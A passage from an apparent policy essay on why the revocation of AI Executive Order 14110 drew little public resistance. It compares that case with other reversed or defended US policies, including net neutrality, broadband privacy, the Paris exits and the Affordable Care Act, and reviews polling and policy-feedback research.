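Organisation changes the later steps of this calculation. Suppose an association has 20,000 members who all support the policy and read its newsletter, which reports the removal and names the person responsible. If one member in ten would change their vote over it, and half of those have a rival to switch to, the association puts 1,000 votes at risk, more than the 750 that came from three-quarters of the electorate.

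Real voters do not go through these steps so neatly. Someone who hears about a repeal from a friend learns at the same time that the policy existed and that it is gone. Voters who already dislike the president will blame him more readily, but they were probably never going to vote for him.

### Where Order 14110 lost its supporters

Most people who might have defended Order 14110 probably did not know it existed. No poll cited here measured awareness of the order directly, but what pollsters say about their work makes this likely. Eileen Yam, who leads Pew's research on science and society, told the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore asks only about general attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even so, about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions. People who need questions this simple are unlikely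 to have heard of the order's confidential reporting duty, which applied to 15 companies at most.

Even people who knew about the order could easily have missed its revocation, which was item (ggg) in a list. On the same day, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, one of the larger stories competing for attention.

Voters should have found it easy to blame Trump for the repeal of Biden's AI order, since he had promised it at a rally and signed it himself. But Republicans who wanted AI rules had little reason to think he opposed all of them. In a 2025 Pew survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Some may have assumed that the new government would replace the order with something better.

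The few people who got that far also had no election soon in which to act, since the next federal vote was more than 21 months away and Trump could not run for president again. Democrats in Congress had not made much of an issue of the repeal, so a voter angry about it could not be sure they would restore the order. Even by September 2026, neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

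### Why poll answers overstate support

The 75 per cent at the top of the chain is often too high, partly because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. In the classic demonstration, described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60 per cent agreed. They asked a similar group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57 per cent agreed. If the two groups were alike, at least 17 per cent of people would have agreed with both statements.

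Polls on AI show a comparable gap. In September 2026, 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew got 58 per cent two years earlier, when it offered a choice between two opposite worries. Opinion may have shifted in between, but in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which is much closer to Pew's figure.

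Most questions about AI rules also leave out the drawbacks the rules might have. Quinnipiac did mention one, asking whether people supported the standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Gallup did so too in 2025. That makes their large majorities more impressive, but less than it appears, because 64 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit. A harder test would ask about higher prices, lost investment or a Chinese lead, though a Chinese lead may worry voters less than it worries politicians. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important.

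People also give opinions on things they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked residents whether the Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although the act did not exist. "Independent safety standards" for AI are at least a real subject, but people polled about them may never have considered them before the survey and may not think about them again.

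Poll results depend on who is asked as well as on the wording. Early polls that advocates quoted often came from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation. In July 2023 it reported that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. YouGov had conducted the poll among people who had signed up to answer surveys online. Such panels can give badly wrong results. One found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but Pew found 3 per cent when it put the same question to a panel recruited at random. Roser (2026) cites this example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data comparison that uses only random samples.

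The majority is still real. Pew used a random sample and a balanced question that let people say they were unsure, and almost three times as many worried about too little regulation as about too much. But the problems above mean that a politician should not assume that all of the 86 per cent who agreed are committed. Anton Leicht counts this agreement among the safety movement's main assets, but in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* he said only that most people seem to "vaguely support" regulation.

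### The fear that opinion may harden

The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that politicians respond to latent opinion as well as to what voters think today. Latent opinion means views that people do not yet hold strongly but could if something aroused them. A careful politician asks how many votes would be at risk after an accident, or after a rival had spent a month advertising on the issue.

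In the invented election, an advertising campaign that raised the share of supporters who knew about the policy from 10 to 50 per cent would increase the number of votes at stake from 750 to 3,750. If an accident then made 40 per cent of the supporters who knew about it care enough to switch, up from 10 per cent, the number would reach 15,000. That is 1.5 per cent of the total, more than the winning margin in many close races.

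Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, interpreted the Annenberg results this way. He told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do", and that whichever party persuaded it could benefit. Some politicians have acted as if they feared the public. In July 2025, when few voters considered AI a priority, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, although organised groups had also lobbied against the freeze. Before the 2026 elections, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, became warier of data centres. A Democratic campaign adviser quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) took this as a sign of public resistance, but he had not seen the governors' private polls.

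Fear of latent opinion did not protect Order 14110, probably because its repeal was hard to attack in a political advert. An advert defending a state chatbot law could show a parent whose child had come to harm after talking to a chatbot, and explain that the law was meant to prevent this. Nobody could point to a person saved by the confidential reports under Order 14110. If a serious accident had followed the repeal within months, Trump's opponents could have used it in an advert. None happened in the spring of 2025, and his advisers could reasonably expect to have their own AI policy in place before one did.

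### Support, intensity and priority in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 people had much more reason to think about AI. A Quinnipiac poll that September, after public warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

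Majorities this large do not by themselves show that opinion changed suddenly. Questions that pollsters have repeated in the same or nearly the same words are a better guide, and they show a more uneven picture. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to such questions, although its respondents come from a panel of volunteers.

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Latest result |
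|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley and Gallup, in Semafor) | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, May 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Worried that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
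| Worried that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |
| Technology is the most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5%, March 2025 | Under 0.5%, July 2026 |

The share of Americans who are uneasy about AI has risen only a little, if at all, since 2023. Among polls of the general public, the Bentley and Gallup poll found the largest increase, but it followed two years of improving attitudes. Support for regulation is harder to track because pollsters keep changing the question, but it was already high in 2025, and the 2026 results look broadly similar.

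Strong feelings about AI seem to have increased, mostly among Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The share of Democrats who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 51 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 50 to 49 per cent. People with intense views are mostly negative about AI. In an October Ipsos survey, which Roser includes in his comparison, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

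This concentration could make AI more clearly a Democratic issue, because Democratic candidates now have more to gain by raising it. It puts less pressure on a Republican president, whose angriest critics on AI were mostly voting against him anyway. But 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 67 per cent of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

These worries still have little influence on how people vote. In Gallup (2026), the technology category was below 0.5 per cent in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1 per cent. Gallup rounds its figures, so the April result may reflect a rise of only a fraction of a point.

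The economy came top in polls before the midterms that gave people a list of issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half called the economy extremely important and half said the same of health care, with the war with Iran third. An AP-NORC survey put living costs far ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said in a Newsweek discussion that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug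 companies.

Voters who care about AI also have different concerns about it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. According to Transformer, every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic ranked human extinction last among its concerns about AI. A politician could satisfy much of the majority that supports regulation with rules on deepfakes or children's chatbots, without restoring the reports on dangerous models that Biden had required.

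Public opposition turns into votes more easily for data centres than for federal AI rules. In a poll cited by EconoTimes, 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. People can see a data centre being built and learn from a planning notice who approved it. A ballot measure also lets them vote against the building without needing a rival candidate, so they can still vote for their usual party.

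## Popular technology and environmental rules that were reversed anyway

Voters can decide about a data centre through a ballot measure, but officials decide whether to keep most national rules. Since 2017, American officials have ended several rules that most people told pollsters they wanted to keep. These rules had much of what Order 14110 lacked. Pollsters had asked about them specifically, and national organisations and some of the country's largest companies defended them.

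### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a regulator with five commissioners nominated by the president, turned it into binding rules. Under the main bans listed in *Net Neutrality Law* (Linebaugh, 2022), a provider could not block a lawful website or app, slow it down, or take money to favour one site's traffic over another's.

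Federal law regulates telecommunications services, such as telephone lines, heavily and information services lightly. In 2014 a court threw out most of the FCC's net neutrality rules because the commission had classified broadband as an information service. The FCC reclassified it as a telecommunications service in 2015. Judges thought the law was ambiguous and let the commission choose, so any three commissioners could change the classification back. Ajit Pai, whom Trump made chairman, proposed doing so in spring 2017.

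On 12 July that year, Amazon, Netflix, Reddit and many smaller sites displayed protest messages to their users, and Google and Facebook publicly backed the existing rules. The American Civil Liberties Union, the American Library Association and Greenpeace also took part. Fight for the Future, the campaign group behind much of the effort, counted more than 5 million emails and 124,000 phone calls to Congress (*Historic day of action for Net Neutrality breaks records*, 2017).

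The industry campaigned less openly. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments, and investigators for New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them. According to internal documents, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. A 19-year-old Californian submitted another 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality. About four million comments were genuine, and officials could hardly identify them.

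In the week before the FCC voted to repeal net neutrality, researchers at the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation explained the rules to 1,077 registered voters and showed them arguments that experts on both sides had checked. Eighty-three per cent then opposed repeal, including 75 per cent of Republicans (*Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*, 2017). When the researchers repeated the exercise the following March, 86 per cent opposed repeal, including 82 per cent of Republicans (*Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*, 2018).

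Few voters get such a briefing, and Republicans who had not had one answered differently. Days after the vote, HuffPost and YouGov asked people who had heard of net neutrality what they thought of the decision. Among Democrats and people who leaned Democratic, 85 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 43 per cent supported it, about a quarter opposed it and the rest were unsure. The Republican majority against repeal consisted largely of people who would object if someone explained the issue to them, and Pai's party could reasonably guess that nobody would do so.

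The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. Many of the groups behind the July protest had won a similar fight in 2012, when websites blacked out their pages to oppose two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act. The Benton Institute's *Online ‘Day of Action’ for Network Neutrality Will Feature Free Speech Arguments* credits those blackouts with helping to get the bills shelved. The bills needed a president's signature and majorities in both houses of Congress, where many members were about to face voters, while the FCC repeal needed the votes of only three unelected commissioners.

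### The attempts to restore the rules

Senate Democrats used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn an agency's recent decision, to try to cancel the net neutrality repeal. Any 30 senators could use the act to bring the question to the floor without the majority leader's consent, as Chuck Schumer, then the minority leader, explains in the Congressional Record (2018). In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore net neutrality. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Lisa Murkowski, joined the Democrats, according to Fortune's *Senate Votes to Halt the Repeal of Net Neutrality Rules* (2018).

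In the Senate, 30 senators could force a vote by petition, but supporters in the House needed 218 signatures and fell well short. The White House opposed the measure anyway. The Express Tribune reported that many politicians expected the issue to bring young people to the polls that autumn. Democrats won the House after a campaign mostly about health care, and in April 2019 it passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules, but the Republican Senate never voted on it.

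Supporters of net neutrality did better in the states. MultiState (2019) counted 39 states that had introduced bills or taken executive action by October 2019, and six that had enacted laws. That month a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal but ruled that the commission could not stop states from making their own rules. California had passed the strongest state law in 2018, and another appeals court later rejected the industry's argument that federal law overrode it.

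Biden took office in 2021 wanting to restore the federal rules, but the FCC was split two to two until September 2023. The Senate never confirmed his first choice for the empty seat, Gigi Sohn, whom the broadband industry opposed. The commission restored the rules in April 2024. Two months later, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what ambiguous laws mean instead of deferring to agencies.

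That ended the commission's freedom to choose. *No More Deference* (2025), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, reports that a federal appeals court then ruled on 2 January 2025 that broadband is an information service. The court said it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The 2024 rules had never taken effect, the law firm Perkins Coie noted. In Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025), the groups that had defended the rules said they would not appeal because they expected nothing from the Supreme Court's current majority. Unless a court disagrees in a future case, Congress would have to change the law before any president's appointees could bring the rules back.

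Trump's officials have put even the state laws under pressure by requiring states that accept broadband grants, which Congress created in 2021, to stop enforcing net neutrality. In September 2026, Trendacosta and Liu (2026), in *California*, urged residents to press their governor, Gavin Newsom, to defend the state's law. In November the state accepted $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people and said it would challenge the condition and stand by its law (Johnson (2026), *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Nine years after losing at the FCC, the campaign still has protections to defend, mainly because it won state laws.

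### Broadband privacy and the Congressional Review Act

In late 2016 the FCC told internet providers to get customers' explicit permission before sharing or selling sensitive data such as their web browsing history. Congress cancelled the rule before it took effect. A senator introduced the resolution on 7 March 2017, and Trump signed it 27 days later, on 3 April (BillTrack50, *US SJRes34*). The Senate passed it by 50 votes to 48 and the House by 215 to 205, according to LegiScan's *US SJR34*. Fifteen House Republicans voted against it.

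Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which Schumer's party would also try to use a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) describes the procedure. An agency must send each finished rule to Congress, and for a limited time members can propose a resolution disapproving it. Opponents cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes out of 100 that a filibuster would require. If both houses pass it and the president signs, the law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it, and courts may not review the decision.

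Presidents veto attempts to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act mainly helps a new president and a friendly Congress cancel the previous administration's rules. The act also gives the new Congress a fresh review period for rules finished in the outgoing administration's last months. If Biden's Commerce Department had finished its AI reporting rule that late, Congress could have cancelled it and barred any similar rule.

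Congress had overturned 20 rules under the Congressional Review Act by November 2021, 16 of them in 2017 and 2018. It overturned 22 more in 2025, by Ballotpedia's (2025) count, and Trump has signed 38 of the 42 resolutions that have become law. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that Republicans stretched the act well beyond the limits in its text.

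The privacy repeal was very unpopular. On 31 March 2017, HuffPost and YouGov found that 74 per cent of adults wanted Trump to veto it and 11 per cent wanted him to sign it. Even after being told that Republicans in Congress had passed the repeal, 72 per cent of Republicans wanted the privacy rules to take effect. YouGov's respondents were volunteers, but the margin is wide enough to leave little doubt that more adults opposed the repeal than supported it.

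More than half of the people in another poll that spring had never heard of the bill, according to SC Magazine. The rule was not yet in force, so its removal changed nothing that customers could see. Telecom companies could simply complain to Congress that Google and Facebook were able to collect similar data without such a rule. Privacy groups objected, but Google and Facebook had little reason to help them. Both companies would back net neutrality that summer, but they earned most of their money from advertising based on users' data. Benton Institute's *Republicans’ rollback of broadband privacy is hideously unpopular* notes that the issue was not a major pledge of Trump's or a prominent part of any congressional Republican's campaign.

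### Two withdrawals from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is a climate accord that nearly every country adopted in December 2015. Each member sets its own target for cutting emissions. Barack Obama joined in 2016 on his own authority, without seeking the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty, and a later president could leave the same way.

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll taken over the next few days, 59 per cent of Americans opposed the decision and 28 per cent supported it, but about two-thirds of Republicans supported it. Researchers at Yale University had earlier found that about half of Republican voters favoured taking part in the agreement. The questions differed, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that some Republicans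 took their view from Trump.

The Paris climate agreement had powerful defenders. Apple, Google and Microsoft signed newspaper advertisements asking Trump to stay in it, and ExxonMobil had also urged him to stay. Within days of his announcement that he would withdraw, more than a thousand mayors, governors, universities and companies had promised to keep to the agreement's goals. But 22 Republican senators, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, had written to ask Trump to withdraw, and he had promised his voters in 2016 that he would.

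The Paris Agreement delayed Trump's withdrawal because no country could give notice until three years after it came into force, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in by 19 February 2021. The delay limited its formal absence to about three and a half months, although Trump had stopped trying to meet the American target in 2017.

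On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Executive Order 14110 on AI, Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In a poll that month by the Associated Press and NORC, about half of Americans opposed leaving and two in ten were in favour. The notice period was only a year this time, and the exit took effect in January 2026. Climate campaigners could help elect a president who would rejoin, as they had in 2020, but they could not make membership outlast the next change of party.

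### The finding that greenhouse gases endanger health

Trump's officials also targeted a climate policy with a much stronger legal foundation. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must limit pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act. In 2009 the EPA formally found that these gases do endanger people. This "endangerment finding" became the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and lorries.

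A president could not cancel the EPA's endangerment finding just by signing an order. Trump's first-day orders in 2025 told agencies to look for regulations that burdened energy production, but the EPA then had to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule, which took until February 2026. Pollsters had rarely asked about the finding by name, but in Yale's national surveys about three-quarters of adults have supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

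Opponents sued within days. Most of the accessible detail on the case comes from Francis Menton, a blogger who strongly supports the repeal and follows the court's docket. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) lists challengers including about 20 states, the cities of New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund. They asked the court to suspend the repeal while it considers the case. In July they also asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA would redo part of its analysis, arguing that the agency had replaced a central justification after the public had commented on a different one.

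By mid-August the judges had not scheduled arguments on the main question, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until 2029, when a Democrat might take office. Menton's *What's Up With The Endangerment Finding Litigation?* (2026) notes that Democratic presidents appointed seven of the court's eleven active judges.

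The timing of the case matters to both sides. If the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA regulate these emissions, a future president could not simply reissue the finding, just as future FCC commissioners cannot simply reclassify broadband. If the case were still open in 2029, a new administration could reverse the repeal itself. Environmental groups have millions of supporters, but their best protection has been a statute that lets them sue and the lawyers to do it.

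### Two reversals that protest helped to stop

In 2017 the Republican Congress that had cancelled the privacy rule also tried to repeal most of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law. By early April, after House leaders had withdrawn their first bill, opposition to it had never risen above 52 per cent in HuffPost's polls. The health bill never became law, but the far more unpopular privacy repeal did.

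The difference was that many people stood to lose health insurance. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, calculated that the version the House passed in May would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Hospitals, doctors' associations and AARP, a large membership organisation for older Americans, all opposed it. People with serious illnesses questioned their representatives at public meetings, and police carried disabled protesters from the corridor outside McConnell's office. Several Republican governors also objected because their states had used the law to extend Medicaid.

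On 28 July the Senate rejected a final, reduced version by 51 votes to 49. Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain were the only Republicans to vote against it, and if one of them had switched, the vice president could have broken the tie. McCain objected as much to the rushed procedure as to the contents. Protest probably helped keep the margin small enough for three senators to decide the vote, but it doesn't deserve all the credit.

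Fear of loss also changed opinion of the law. In tracking polls by the health research group KFF, more Americans disliked the Affordable Care Act than liked it for most of the years before 2017. The balance tipped in its favour that year, when repeal became a real possibility. Millions of patients already relied on the law before it gained majority support.

Federal land has a smaller but similar constituency. In June 2025 Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, tried to use Trump's budget bill to make the government sell between 2.2 and 3.3 million acres in the western states. Hunting and fishing groups, whose members are often Republicans, sent their senators a large number of complaints. The official who decides what a budget bill may contain ruled out Lee's first version. Senators from Idaho and Montana opposed the sale, and a few House Republicans led by Ryan Zinke of Montana threatened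 to vote against the entire bill. Lee dropped the plan on 28 June, about two and a half weeks after publishing it. Three days later the Senate struck a freeze on state AI laws from the same bill.

The hunters' victory had limits. Later that year Congress used the Congressional Review Act, on nearly party-line votes, to cancel plans governing federal land in Montana, Wyoming, North Dakota and Alaska. These plans decide where companies may mine or drill, which can matter more to wildlife than the sale of a few parcels. Far fewer people noticed, because the plans run to hundreds of pages and the land stays public.

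The health care coalition suffered a larger defeat. The 2025 budget law, which passed without Lee's land sale, cut Medicaid and clean-energy tax credits. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. Vice President Vance broke a tie to pass it in the Senate. Republicans wrote the law so that most states would not have to apply its new Medicaid work requirements until January 2027, two months after the midterm elections.

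### What separated the losses from the successful defences

| Decision | Loss that people could see | Who had to agree | Organised defenders | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality repeal, 2017 | Mostly a future risk | Three FCC commissioners | Large websites and digital rights groups | Eight months | Repealed; state laws remain |
| Privacy repeal, 2017 | None yet | Both houses and the president | Privacy groups | 27 days | Repealed |
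| Paris Agreement exits, 2017 and 2025 | None immediate | The president | Green groups, cities and many companies | Months in 2017; none in 2025 | Left twice, rejoined once |
| Endangerment repeal, 2026 | Slow and indirect | The EPA, with White House backing | Green groups, states and cities | About a year | Repealed; in court |
| Health law repeal, 2017 | Insurance | Both houses and the president | Hospitals, doctors and AARP | Seven months | Failed |
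| Land sale, 2025 | Places to hunt, fish and walk | Both houses and the president | Hunting and fishing groups | Two and a half weeks | Dropped |

In both successful defences, people could picture the loss as their own, and the decision needed the votes of several legislators who were worried about voters at home. The Senate was so evenly divided that campaigners had to persuade only three or four Republicans, and they knew which ones. Opinion polls do not distinguish the successful defences from the reversals. Neither does the number of officials involved, because the privacy repeal had to pass the same two houses as the health bill, in the same year.

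When one person makes a decision, opponents have no swing votes to win over. Apple and ExxonMobil failed to persuade Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement because the decision was his alone and his own voters mostly approved of leaving. The cannabis industry got around this problem in 2018 only because a senator from the president's party, whose state's cannabis industry was under threat, was willing to block nominations.

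Existing organisations seem to matter more than time. The hunters had less time than the privacy groups, but they already had members, newsletters and the phone numbers of western senators. They also had practice from 2017, when they made a Utah congressman withdraw a similar bill. The net neutrality campaigners were well organised and had eight months, but still lost at the FCC. Their time and numbers helped mainly afterwards, in Sacramento and other state capitals.

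Order 14110 was the more vulnerable case in each of these comparisons. Trump could end it alone, which he did on his first day, and its reports were secret. A movement as large as the one for net neutrality could have protested more loudly in January 2025, and perhaps got a state to copy the reporting duty sooner, but the record of the Paris Agreement gives little reason to think Trump would have kept the order.

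Six hand-picked decisions can't show how often public support protects a policy. The four reversals are here because they are well-known examples of officials ignoring majorities, so they don't show that majorities usually lose. It is harder to correct for missing cases where public support worked, because when a politician reads the polls and leaves a popular programme alone, there is no vote or protest to study. No president has tried to abolish Medicare, and this may be the best evidence that a constituency can protect a policy.

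### How often policy follows the majority

Political scientists have measured how often policy matches public opinion by comparing poll results with what the government did. In *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998), Alan Monroe examined more than 500 poll questions and found that the outcome matched the majority's wishes 55 per cent of the time. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies across the American states and found a match only about half the time. Policy was closer to opinion on subjects that got a lot of public attention, as the fights over health insurance and broadband privacy also suggest.

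The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They checked whether the federal government made each of 1,779 policy changes within four years, using changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Changes that four in five Americans supported happened about 43 per cent of the time, while those that only one in five affluent Americans supported still happened about 18 per cent of the time. Once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no separate effect.

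That last result has drawn the most criticism. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same data and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Because the two groups agreed so often, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government was responding to. The critics did not dispute that most changes the public supports fail to happen.

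Both sides of that dispute can agree that most proposed changes fail whatever the public thinks of them, because a new law has to get through committees, two houses and the president, and opponents can stop it at any stage. This makes it hard to pass something new, such as a licensing law for AI, but also hard to repeal an existing statute. Executive orders are much less protected, since a new president can revoke them without going through Congress.

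## Whether policies last by winning defenders or by escaping attention

Congress seldom repeals a statute outright, yet some statutes lose most of their effect within a few years while others last for generations. Political scientists have often explained the difference by policy feedback, in which people or firms defend a policy because they would lose something without it. This process seems to have saved the lenient federal policy on cannabis. A study of American referendums supports a rival explanation, that most policies last because people stop thinking about them. Anyone who wants a rule to survive should recruit supporters if the first explanation is right, but hope that nobody brings the rule up if the second is.

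### A reform that held and one that eroded

Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of agencies and lobbies and led businesses to adapt in ways that would be expensive to reverse.

Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly which routes and at what fares, which protected established airlines from competition. Congress opened the market and set a date for abolishing the board. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competition, and those that couldn't adapt merged or failed. Within a few years, an airline that wanted its old protection back had no agency to ask, and its rivals depended on open competition. Passengers gained too, but each gained too little to have a reason to organise.

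The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, with support from both parties, but its reforms eroded. Congress kept the same procedures for passing tax bills, and the lobbyists who had won the old breaks were still in business. George H. W. Bush had been vice president when Ronald Reagan signed the act, but as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks. According to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, the tax code was full of loopholes again by 2013.

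In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last, because voters have not yet seen its effects. He put the most weight on interest groups, which notice gains and losses even in the details of regulations. He made a partial exception for subjects that people follow closely. Americans liked the Affordable Care Act's protection for people with existing illnesses and disliked its requirement to buy insurance, and only the protection lasted.

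Patashnik also cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on how long federal programmes last. In its first ten years, a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of termination each year, and about 15 per cent of programmes end within twenty years. A constant annual risk of 1 per cent would end about 18 per cent in that time, so the risk must fall as programmes age. Patashnik attributes this to the time a programme needs to build a constituency, but the same pattern would appear if opponents lost interest.

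### Why defenders often fail to appear

Researchers have mostly studied policy feedback in programmes that plainly have it, such as Medicare and Social Security. Patashnik and Zelizer looked for the reasons it fails, one of which is that a programme's benefits are too small to be worth defending. In the 1960s, officials designed the Model Cities programme to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. Members of Congress wanted a share for their own voters, and by the time the bill passed, 227 congressional districts could apply for the same total funding. No city had much reason to defend the programme, and within a few years the government folded it into another fund.

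Delay has a similar effect. Workers began paying for Social Security in 1937, but Congress had put off the first regular pensions until 1942. Another old-age program was already paying people, and it was gaining more supporters. In 1939 Congress moved the date up to 1940 and made the pensions more generous.

Opponents can also frighten the people a policy would help. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare and charged the richest pensioners up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would have to pay the $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who would have gained the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

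The closest parallel to AI safety rules is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another financial crash. Six in ten Republican voters favoured tighter bank regulation at the time, but Patashnik and Zelizer thought the law's benefits were "too diffuse and long-term" for voters to come to rely on them, since people don't notice a crash that doesn't happen. The financial industry did notice the law's costs, and 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act in the first three months of 2011. By September 2013 regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines due by then. Patashnik and Zelizer also wondered whether the rules would still seem necessary if the stock market were booming ten years later. In 2018 Congress loosened them for many mid-sized banks.

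Galvin and Thurston conclude in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that policies do not often generate their own support, and that when they do, the most important defenders may not be voters. Charities have protected the tax deduction for charitable gifts since 1917, mostly out of public view. Galvin and Thurston say the Affordable Care Act also owed its survival to hospitals, other providers and insurers. Republicans who got insurance through the act became more likely to support it, but not necessarily to support the Democrats. Galvin and Thurston also suggest that the more closely voters associate a policy with one party, the more vulnerable it may be when the other party takes power.

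### The clean-energy credits

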